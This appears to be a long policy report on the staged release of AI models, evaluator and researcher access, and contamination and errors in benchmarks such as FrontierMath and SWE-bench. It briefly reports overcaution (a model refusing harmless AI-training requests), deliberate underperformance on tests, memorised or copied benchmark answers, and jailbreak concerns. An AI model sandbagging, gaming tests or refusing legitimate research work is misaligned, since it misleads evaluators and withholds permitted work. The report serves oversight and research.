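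Security fixes can help attackers by showing where the flaws were. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2. The model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases by studying security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim. Delaying a model's release for longer would not solve this problem if software makers left the same gap between publishing a fix and delivering it.

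People also disagree about whether restricting models helps defenders. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argues that the systems that stop one attack can help stop many more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend against a security breach involving OpenAI. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI replies in The Next Web's article that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's example shows that an open-weight model can help defenders in an emergency, but not whether the same model helps attackers more. The balance probably differs between a technology company and a hospital.

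### A fixed date or a safety finding

Proprietary periods can end on a fixed date because a team's claim to exclusive use weakens with time, and because releasing the data early or late rarely does lasting harm to anyone else. The satellite positions in Rubin's images likewise go out of date within days.

The danger of a capable model falls when defenders repair software or developers improve their safeguards, and neither happens on a fixed schedule. A developer that promised to publish weights after twelve months could therefore have to do so while the model was still too dangerous to release, and could not undo the release. It would be better to require a finding that release is safe enough, but that test also has problems.

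Nobody can prove a model safe. Anthropic said that testers had not found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but it expected that somebody eventually would. It also believed that no developer could prevent every minor jailbreak, and argued that companies could hardly release anything if the government withdrew a model for each one. Regulators therefore need to decide how much risk is acceptable before they can say whether a model passes.

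Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for this purpose with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. The first score would fall as other models caught up, so the same jailbreak might justify withdrawing a model at first but not six months later.

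Whoever decides that a model is safe to release may also have an interest in the answer. A developer that wants revenue may be too quick to find its model safe, while one that profits from scarcity may be too slow. Officials have different incentives, but may favour some companies over others. A condition without a date also makes planning difficult. Astronomers know to the day when an archive will release a file, whereas Fable 5's customers spent 19 days not knowing when, or whether, they would get the model back.

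Some arrangements combine a date with a condition. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, which puts pressure on the company to act. The June order limits how long officials may review a model before partners get it, but does not require the developer to release it afterwards. Anthropic will reconsider its six-week delay on a set date and may extend it. However, Anthropic chose the date and will decide whether its own progress is good enough, so outsiders have to trust its judgement.

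A fixed date is less risky for a step the developer can reverse. If Anthropic opened a hosted model in January and found a serious jailbreak in February, it could restrict the model again. If it had published the weights, it could only warn people.

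## What outside researchers need from AI models and what they get

A developer that hosts its model can fix mistakes after release, but outside researchers can study only what the developer's interface exposes, and they can start only when the developer lets them. Since 2023, several groups have tried to work out how much this restricts research and what access would be enough.

### What researchers say they need

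*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) is an early systematic study of the access that AI safety research requires. It sorts this access into five categories: sampling (replies to prompts and sometimes the probabilities of other possible words), fine-tuning, inspecting a model's internals, modifying those internals, and background materials (such as training data, copies saved during training, and families of related models that differ only in size or training).

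They then recorded how the researchers behind 66 safety papers had obtained the models they studied.

| Where the researchers worked | Their own organisation's model | Commercial interface | Open-weight model | More than one of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies and private laboratories | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Universities | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

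The kind of access researchers used varied with the kind of research. Five of the 15 papers that evaluated models' abilities or safety relied on a commercial interface alone, but none of the 25 papers on interpretability, which tries to explain how a model produces its answers, did so.

The counts probably overstate the companies' share of safety research, because the search started with papers from five AI organisations and then added work that cited them. Published papers also can't show which projects researchers gave up, so Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers. Seven of them, all based mainly at universities, said they often chose projects based on the access they had. One said a university laboratory had dropped entire projects in favour of others "to avoid the limitations".

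Eight interviewees complained that developers gave too little information about their models. Without enough information, a researcher may observe a real behaviour but explain it wrongly. In one case, a researcher attributed a model's behaviour to training on human ratings, and learned after publication that the model had never been trained that way.

Several interviewees said that sending prompts and reading the replies was enough for much of model evaluation, though the cost of running thousands of prompts could be a problem. Those who studied abilities found only in the largest models were worse off, because the best models they could download lacked them.

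Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a separate research interface that offers output probabilities, fine-tuning, model families and more information about training. It should also keep old model versions available. Astronomers can return to archived data decades later, but nobody can repeat an experiment on a hosted model once the developer has retired it.

Open-weight models have improved greatly since these interviews and now trail the best closed ones by months. This helps researchers study how language models work in general, but is much less useful for finding out whether a particular closed model is safe.

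### How limited access can hide a dangerous ability

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) discuss checking closed models for dangerous abilities before release. They describe evaluators' access by how deeply they can examine the model, what the developer tells them and how long they have. Their main concern is false negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous ability that the model has.

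Safeguards can hide a model's abilities. If a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, an evaluator using the public version can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Testing a version without refusal training would show which. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal, and measurements of a model's activations may show that it is deliberately doing badly on a test.

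Rare behaviour is also hard to find by asking questions. Suppose a model gives a harmful one-word answer to a certain question once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has only a 10% chance of seeing it, and even 10,000 tries raise that chance only to 63%. If the interface shows the probability of each possible word, the evaluator can see the 1 in 10,000 probability after asking once. Longer answers are harder to check this way because many wordings could be equally harmful.

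Evaluators who have only a few days tend to rely on existing tests and simple prompts. They have no time to build the software that lets a model use tools or work through a long task, so a low score may reflect rushed testing rather than the model's ability. More time also reduces false alarms, because evaluators can try to reproduce a surprising result before reporting it. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a week or less.

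They propose three access levels, each of which adds to the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts, replies and written reasoning; versions without refusal training; safety filters that evaluators can turn off | Hidden instructions, sensitive topics in the training data, details of safeguards, brief statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 working days |
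| 2 | Fine-tuning, output probabilities and the safety filters' responses | How the company ran its tests, and how it set up the model for customers | At least 20 working days |
| 3 | Full activations, and fine-tuning towards any goal | A detailed breakdown of the training data, and complete internal test reports | More than 20 working days |

Level 1 might be enough for a minor update, while Level 3 would suit a model whose release depends on the evaluators' findings. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer Level 2. They also warn that one kind of access can't simply replace another. For example, an evaluator who has seen all the training data may still find it very hard to uncover a deliberately hidden behaviour through prompts.

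The case for Level 3 is more speculative. Deep access has proved most useful on models with public weights, and as of January 2026 outside evaluators had not tried it on a closed model. It would probably help there too, since the methods are the same, but nobody has measured how many additional dangerous abilities evaluators would find with it.

### The kinds of access now in use

#### Interfaces and shared services

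Most outsiders study closed models through the same interfaces that paying customers use. OpenAI has a programme that subsidises this access for researchers, but it does not let them examine the model's internals. In Bucknall and Trager's sample, researchers mostly used such access for evaluations.

Researchers who study models' internals mostly use open-weight models, often small ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers. Among those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing would score about 25%. Much better open-weight models were available by then, so secrecy can't be the only obstacle. Running the larger models takes many linked processors and engineering skills that most university groups lack.

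With their shared service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), research groups don't each have to load and manage their own copy of a large model, as they would at an ordinary computing centre. A European counterpart, eDIF, uses the same software on computers at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. In a pilot, 16 researchers used it to examine and alter models' internals, with some trouble from slow downloads and interrupted runs. Researchers don't need a developer's approval for each experiment on either service, because the models' weights are already public.

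#### Biological models

Some AI models work with DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They can help design medicines, and a few might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, published a framework for managed access to such models, under which developers would vet users before letting them use a model. The NIH controls access to genetic data in a similar way, but it does so to protect the people whose data it holds, while the developer of a biological model would be trying to protect the public from misuse.

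Vetting is also harder to organise for biological models. University groups build many of them and have traditionally put the weights online, and a small laboratory has no staff to check applicants or monitor what they do. A shared vetting service could spare each group that work.

#### Tests by selected evaluators

Developers let selected organisations test some models before release. The testers include government bodies such as AISI and CAISI, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, with details of known weaknesses, so that the two bodies could look for more. METR published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

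Testing a model before release can miss what happens inside the company while it is still developing the model. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot study of that risk, with access that did not depend on any release. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models and the unedited reasoning that the models write before answering. Four competitors agreed to this within the same month, so an outside body can examine unreleased models from several companies.

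#### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Nolan (2026) reported the commitment on 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

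Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators, including the consulting company Accenture, can watch a model develop during training and speak directly to employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work and named SecureBio, another outside evaluator.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the employees' conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

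METR had already reviewed some of Anthropic's internal documents. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear. In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of Anthropic's account of the risks from automating AI research. It wrote that the account did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and imprecise questions.

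In November, METR published two reviews based on far more nonpublic information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish that disagreement, which is some evidence that the evaluators can speak freely.

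The other review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were cuts and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know what they are taking on trust. But they can't form their own view of the evidence, much of which METR said was open to several interpretations.

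Astronomers who doubted the K2-18b claims could get the same files once the exclusive period ended, but redactions have no end date. Some of the redacted information might be safe to publish after a year or two, when rivals have moved on. A promise to review old redactions would eventually let others check METR's judgement.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to fit that description better than Accenture, which makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluators, what they should see or how they should report it.

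Irene Solaiman, who drew up the six-level scale of release and is now head of policy at Hugging Face, said that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. Tests will be hard to repeat when only six people at one organisation can see the evidence. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

### The gap between insiders and outsiders

A few evaluators now have access like an employee's, but most outside researchers don't. In *Third-party model access*, Nardo (2026) calls the difference between what a developer's staff can use and what outsiders can use a "model access gap", and calls a small gap "model access parity". These outsiders include safety researchers, auditors and others trying to make AI development go well.

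Outside researchers can have less access than a developer's own staff because the developer never releases its best model, or releases it months after staff start using it. Public versions may also have safeguards that block legitimate research. Some safety researchers who tried Fable 5 said it refused harmless requests about training AI models, while others who did similar work had no trouble. Price is another barrier, since a company's own researchers may be able to run far more experiments than a university can afford.

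Outside researchers who get a new model later than the company's own staff can't study it in the meantime, and those who use AI as a research assistant fall behind colleagues who have the better model. Suppose the newest model lets a researcher do four times as much as they could unaided, and the one from six months earlier lets them do twice as much. A group of outsiders with the older model would then do half the work of an equally large group inside the company. If AI keeps speeding up research, a delay that hardly mattered in 2024 could leave outsiders unable to check or contribute to the most important work.

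The argument for parity depends on whether outsiders would do work that insiders would not. They probably would, because employees have a financial interest in their company's success, while outsiders can compare several companies' models and publish results that a company would prefer to keep quiet. The Landsat studies also found that newcomers brought new topics. But a head start for insiders does less harm where outsiders can learn the same thing from an open-weight model a few months later.

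Parity also conflicts with the purpose of staged release. Anthropic limited even its own employees' use of the model it delayed in November, because it considered the safeguards inadequate. Giving hundreds of outside researchers the same model would have weakened that precaution. A more modest goal would be to admit safety researchers as early as commercial partners. Project Glasswing chose its first members mainly for the software and infrastructure they run, so a safety group could not have joined just by improving its security.

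The barriers also change quickly. In June 2026, access to Fable 5 suddenly depended on a person's nationality. Nardo published the case for wider access on 1 July, then admitted in a second piece the next day to having no great ideas for ensuring it.

### Cost, security and trade secrets

Developers have reasons to limit outsiders' access. It takes up processors that could serve customers, and somebody has to set up accounts, answer questions and keep an unfinished model running while engineers change the systems around it. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person to save time. These would reduce negotiation and paperwork but not the cost of computing. For a small number of evaluators, that cost is probably minor compared with the cost of training the model.

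Security is a harder problem. A model without safeguards could help criminals, as could a list of the weaknesses in a company's filters. Evaluators may also be easier to attack than the developer. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

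Adding outside evaluators need not increase the risk much if they work on the developer's own systems. If 2,000 employees can use an unreleased model and the company admits 40 outsiders, the number of people who could misuse it rises by 2%. The risk could rise by more if the outsiders take files back to a less secure office, which is a good reason to give them company computers, as Anthropic did with METR.

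A model's outputs can reveal trade secrets even when its weights never leave the developer's machines. At each step, a language model produces an internal list of numbers, say 8,000 of them, and uses it to calculate a score for each of perhaps 100,000 possible next words. Each full set of scores is a combination of the same 8,000 patterns. Someone who collects more than 8,000 full sets can count the independent patterns in them and so learn the length of the internal list. A competitor could use that length to infer something about the model's size and design. Showing the probabilities of only a few words makes the calculation harder but the interface less useful for research.

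An evaluator who works with several companies might also pass one company's secrets to another without meaning to. Developers have some reason to worry, since METR examined internal models from four competitors in early 2026. But this breadth makes METR valuable, because an evaluator who has seen only one company can't tell whether its practices are unusually good or bad.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of use and rooms where evaluators read documents without copying them. That is reasonable for small groups under close supervision. The breach at UK Biobank, where nobody checked exported files, suggests that large programmes need more caution.

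### What European rules require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the most detailed official expectations for evaluator access. Companies that make general-purpose models can choose to sign it to show how they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. It covers models that could cause serious harm on a large scale, for example by helping people make weapons or attack computer systems.

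Signatories to the code must give model evaluators adequate access, information and time. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. Where appropriate, evaluators should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, the model's hidden instructions and training data, and the results of past tests. After release, signatories must let outside evaluators use the least restricted versions and read the models' reasoning to keep looking for problems.

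Much depends on what counts as appropriate. Charnock and colleagues interpret the code as making their Level 1 the minimum, with Level 2 representing the most advanced current practice and Level 3 going beyond it. They accept that others may disagree. A company could argue, for example, that fine-tuning is too great a security risk for a particular model.

Even so, 20 working days would be a large improvement on the week or less that evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The code does little for researchers whose work is unrelated to serious risks. For example, it gives a linguist studying how a closed model handles grammar no right to see the model's activations.

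### Who should choose the researchers

Developers now mostly decide who gets special access. They know their models best and can act quickly, but they are choosing who will judge them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. Even if the proposal is sincere, a company under financial pressure might invite fewer critics or remove more from their reports.

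Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Unlike embedded evaluators, bank supervisors answer to public authorities, and a bank can't send them away. Amodei wants governments to make other leading developers accept evaluators too, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for new legislation. In an agreement with the White House, American companies have also pledged to work with independent evaluators. A law could stop a company from refusing evaluators altogether, but it would still need to settle who picks them and who pays.

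Governments could make the choice themselves, and officials can draw on secret intelligence about threats, which companies and universities cannot. But the US government's interventions in 2026 are a poor model for research access. Officials approved GPT-5.6 Sol's first customers one by one, without published criteria, and their order on Fable 5 excluded foreign researchers whatever their research. Officials would be better placed to check applicants for security risks than to judge which research is worth doing.

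In 2024, Mozilla proposed a programme in which an independent body would mediate between developers and researchers. This would stop a developer from turning down an applicant just because it feared the results, and would let a researcher apply once to study several companies' models. The mediator would need funding that did not depend on pleasing the companies, and it could do little if they ignored its decisions.

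Such a body might choose between applicants as telescope committees do. Working scientists would rank short proposals for time on a closed model, and the highest-ranked would get it until the time ran out. This suits large AI models in some ways. The processors that run them are expensive, so time is scarce and somebody has to set priorities. A committee would also be open to a newcomer with an unusual question, who would be unlikely to be on a company's list of trusted partners.

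The comparison is weaker in another respect, because the owner of an AI model is also the subject of the research. STScI loses nothing if a planet turns out to have no methane, but a developer could lose customers or face new regulation because of what a researcher finds. The developer should therefore have no say in who sits on the committee. It would still need the power to refuse an experiment that threatened its security, and it could abuse that power to avoid embarrassment. Requiring it to give written reasons, which the committee could reject, would make such abuse harder.

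The committee would also have to protect applicants' ideas from the developer. STScI keeps the full scientific case for each programme confidential. Confidentiality would matter even more in AI, because a developer's own scientists may be working on the same question and could run the experiment as soon as they read the proposal, without applying for time. The committee could tell the developer how much computing and what kind of access a project needs, and keep the scientific argument confidential until the work is done.

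Anonymous review like JWST's would need an extra step, because someone has to know who an applicant is before giving them a model without safeguards. Scientists could first rank anonymous proposals, and a security team could then check the people behind the successful ones, much as the Census Bureau checks researchers after judging their projects.

Peer review of proposals is too slow for tests before a model's release. JWST selects programmes once a year, whereas the restricted stage of GPT-5.6 Sol lasted 13 days. A standing group of evaluators would have to run those tests, and the review committee could handle longer studies of models that the developer had promised to keep available.

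A committee can only allocate time that it controls. NASA pays for its telescopes, so it can set the terms on which astronomers use them. Private investors paid for the leading AI models, and a developer that disliked a committee's choices could withdraw unless a law or contract prevented it.

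## Releasing or withholding AI evaluation data

Researchers who can't study a closed model directly have to rely on its test scores. To check a score, they need the evaluation data behind it: the questions, the answer key and the recorded runs, which show what the model did on each question. But unlike a telescope image, which stays useful however many astronomers study it, a test question can lose its value once it is published online. Developers train their models on much of the internet, and a model that has seen a question before may remember the answer instead of working it out.

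### How contamination raises a score

The presence of test questions in a model's training data is called contamination. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can truly solve 60% of questions like them. If it has memorised the answers to 20 of the 100, it gets those 20 right, plus 60% of the other 80, which is 48. It scores 68%. In general, a model that can solve a share *p* of questions and has memorised a share *m* of the test scores

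*s* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*p*.

A rival that truly solves 65% and has memorised nothing would rank below it.

One way to detect this is to keep some questions secret as a held-out set. The model in the example would score about 60% on those, and the eight-point gap would reveal the problem. But the held-out set has to be large. With 50 secret questions, a score typically varies by about seven points by chance, so an eight-point gap is weak evidence. With 1,000, it varies by about one and a half points.

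The effect of contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, seems to vary widely. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers added test questions to a model's training data. Scores changed on several tests, including some whose questions had not been added, and the effect shrank as training went on. At the other extreme, *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites a check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming-contest problems and none of ten recent ones.

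### Markers, rotation and secret questions

The simplest way to release a test is to publish all of it and ask developers not to train on it. The test's owner can put a unique string of characters in every file as a marker, so that developers can find those files and leave them out. A model that later reproduces the marker has probably trained on them. This method depends on developers' cooperation, as *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out. It also fails if someone copies a question into a blog post without the marker. As an alternative, *BetterBench* (2024) suggests encrypting the files and publishing the key. That keeps out software that collects web pages for training, but anyone who wants the questions can still decrypt them.

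Other tests replace their questions before many models can learn them. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of about 1,000 questions, many based on recent contests, news articles and datasets. Each update replaces about a sixth of them, so the whole test changes roughly every six months. The owners keep new questions private for a month, then publish them but continue to use them. In the worst case, a model that had memorised every public question and could solve 60% of the rest would score 93% overall. It would score only about 60% on the newest sixth, so anyone who compared the two scores would notice the difference.

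*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from programming contests and, instead of keeping them secret, records when each one appeared so that testers can give a model only problems newer than its training data. Several models did much worse on these newer problems. GPT-4o's scores, for instance, dropped on problems released after October 2023, about when its training data ended.

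A drop in scores on later contests could also mean that the problems got harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes a way to account for this, using models trained after all the problems had appeared. If their scores also fall, the problems probably got harder. For one DeepSeek model, this method showed no clear break in scores at the end of the training data, only a hint that the model had been trained on some problems from a few months earlier.

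Rotating questions works only while somebody keeps adding new ones. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training AI agents, still used a version of LiveCodeBench whose problems end in April 2025. The developers of a model trained in 2026 could have included all of them in its training data. The best models now score about 90%, according to *LiveCodeBench* by Vals AI, which compares models and no longer runs the test on new ones.

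In a third approach, the test's owner keeps most questions secret and runs the test itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, does this with puzzles meant to measure how well a system adapts to unfamiliar tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists three main sets in the second version of its test: 400 public tasks for practice, 120 "semi-private" tasks and 120 private ones. The semi-private tasks are for testing commercial models, which requires sending the questions to the company that would gain most from keeping them.

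ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to retain its questions. It also releases a new version of the test about once a year, in case some questions leak anyway. Sponsors, who include AI companies, get no early access to the questions and cannot delay results. ARC Prize publishes scores within 30 days of a model's public release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model was already public.

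In June 2026, this rule on retention conflicted with Anthropic's precautions. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the model's safety documentation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its secret questions on the model under those terms. So for a time, one of the better-protected tests could not measure one of the most capable models. In July, ARC Prize published semi-private scores for a later Anthropic model in *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

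### Who holds the FrontierMath problems

Secret questions are a fair test only if the companies being tested do not have them. The best-known dispute over this concerns FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI announced the set in November 2024 without naming its main sponsor, OpenAI. Soon afterwards, OpenAI reported a record FrontierMath score for its o3 model.

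Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

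Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know any of this. Most thought only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that drew wide attention to the matter, Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

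Even if OpenAI kept that promise, having the test gave it an advantage over its competitors, who did not have it. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* argues that a developer who can run a hard test at any time can use it to learn which changes improve a model. Choosing between versions this way can raise the score without any test questions entering the training data.

The 50 held-out problems were supposed to allow an independent check, but they were not ready when OpenAI announced its score. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer criticised Epoch AI for muddled statements about the set, because one official had suggested it already existed while another said the team was still building it. The set is also too small to detect a modest advantage, and OpenAI would get the problem statements, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them.

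One of Epoch AI's newer collections, described in its *FrontierMath*, consists of problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI charges for the programs that check proposed solutions but promises to offer them to everyone on the same terms. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 more problems, which were still unsolved in August 2026 and are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. Epoch AI can publish problems like these from the start because there is no answer key to leak, but each problem stops being a test of this kind once someone publishes a solution.

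### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was public from the start, and for a year and a half it was a standard measure of AI models' programming ability. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug that programmers fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies tests it cannot see. In 2024, OpenAI had experienced engineers pick the 500 problems from 1,699 candidates, with three people reviewing each problem.

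By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated why. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

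- in 35.5%, the hidden tests demanded details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function;
- in 18.8%, they checked for extra features that the description had not asked for;
- the other 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI had picked problems that its model struggled with, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole test. But those faults alone affect about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports the organization's earlier estimate of a 5 to 10% error rate, but now labels the test "Flawed". If no model could pass those 82 problems fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, not far above what the best models had already scored.

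GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting that the problem description did not mention, yet the model's written reasoning referred to the software version that introduced the setting. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or the wording of the description for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

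The two defects, tests that reject correct answers and models' prior exposure to the problems, made each other worse. A model that remembers the original fix passes such a test, while an equally capable model that writes a different correct fix can fail. OpenAI showed that models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised any model's score.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended the public part of another, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. The next day, a programmer who had checked 100 of its problems with an AI model's help posted *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. Many of the problems' tests barely checked the intended feature. One required the wrong answer because it came from a version of the software with a bug that its programmers later fixed.

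OpenAI reached a similar conclusion several months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public problems in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. An automated review with a final human check had found 200 broken problems, and a separate review by engineers had found 249. By then, the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on 8 July. OpenAI did not name a successor, but called for new tests written specifically for AI models by experienced programmers.

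### Errors in secret tests

Publication helped ruin SWE-bench Verified, but it also let people find the faults in both tests. One person with no special access took only a day to challenge OpenAI's recommendation. Another outsider, FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known public set of expert questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers.

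Almost nobody outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could check FrontierMath like this. Epoch AI reviewed a random sample early on and found errors in about one problem in 20. Its later *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed a 10% error rate to be cautious. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

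In the end, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected and 12 removed, out of an original 350. Every model's score went up, though the ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). For a year and a half, the test had made AI look worse at mathematics than it was. Epoch AI deserves credit for finding the errors and publishing the count. But outsiders could not have forced a correction, as they could with a public test, and an owner less interested in accuracy might never have looked for errors.

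Truong and colleagues propose a compromise in which the owner keeps the questions secret but publishes what the test is meant to measure, how it is scored and the evidence that it works. Their model is the SAT, the American university entrance exam, whose owner publishes studies of how well scores predict later grades. This is a sensible minimum, but it would not have revealed FrontierMath's errors, because readers can't find wrong answers from a description of the test. An owner could also pay a second group of experts to check the answers under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the error rate they find.

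### Dangerous questions

Some evaluation questions would be dangerous to publish even after everyone had stopped using them. A good test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would include questions about a step that usually goes wrong, and its answer key would contain instructions for getting it right. A record of a capable model's answers could be even more dangerous if they were more detailed than the key.

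Outsiders have good reason to want evaluation data. In its safety documentation for Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for new ones. It called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. To check it, a biologist would need to see the evaluation questions and the model's answers.

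The best solution is probably to let vetted experts read the evaluation data on the owner's computers, much as health researchers do with genetic data. The experts could then publish whether they agree with the owner's conclusions. Owners of hacking tests could eventually release some of the material, because an exploit becomes less dangerous once most users have installed the fix.

### Recorded runs and unpublished results

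Readers can't tell from a score alone how a model earned it. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI did, because some models had copied the solution from the project's history instead of working it out, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. On another test, Fable 5's safeguards passed about 35% of tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The switch was recorded in a separate log, not in the reply, so anyone who read only the replies would have credited Fable 5 with the older model's work.

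Organisations differ in how much of this material they release. ARC Prize publishes models' outputs, costs and individual scores on its public tasks. It also publishes replays of runs on its newest test. Epoch AI recommends its online viewer for reading runs on FrontierMath's public problems. The UK government, which runs AISI, has a public library of test software. It includes a version of LiveBench, described in UKGovernmentBEIS's *LiveBench*, so outsiders can repeat that test.

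Evidence from inside the companies is harder to get. OpenAI's February audit included a few revealing exchanges, which let readers judge those examples but not how common they were. Readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic face a similar problem. Companies can also leave out a test on which a model did badly, and readers can't know that it exists. Publishing a list of planned tests before the results are known would let readers see which ones were left out.

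### Would a fixed expiry date work?

An expiry date would suit some of these data much better than others.

| Data | When to release them | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Within about 30 days of the model's release | People are already deciding whether to use the model |
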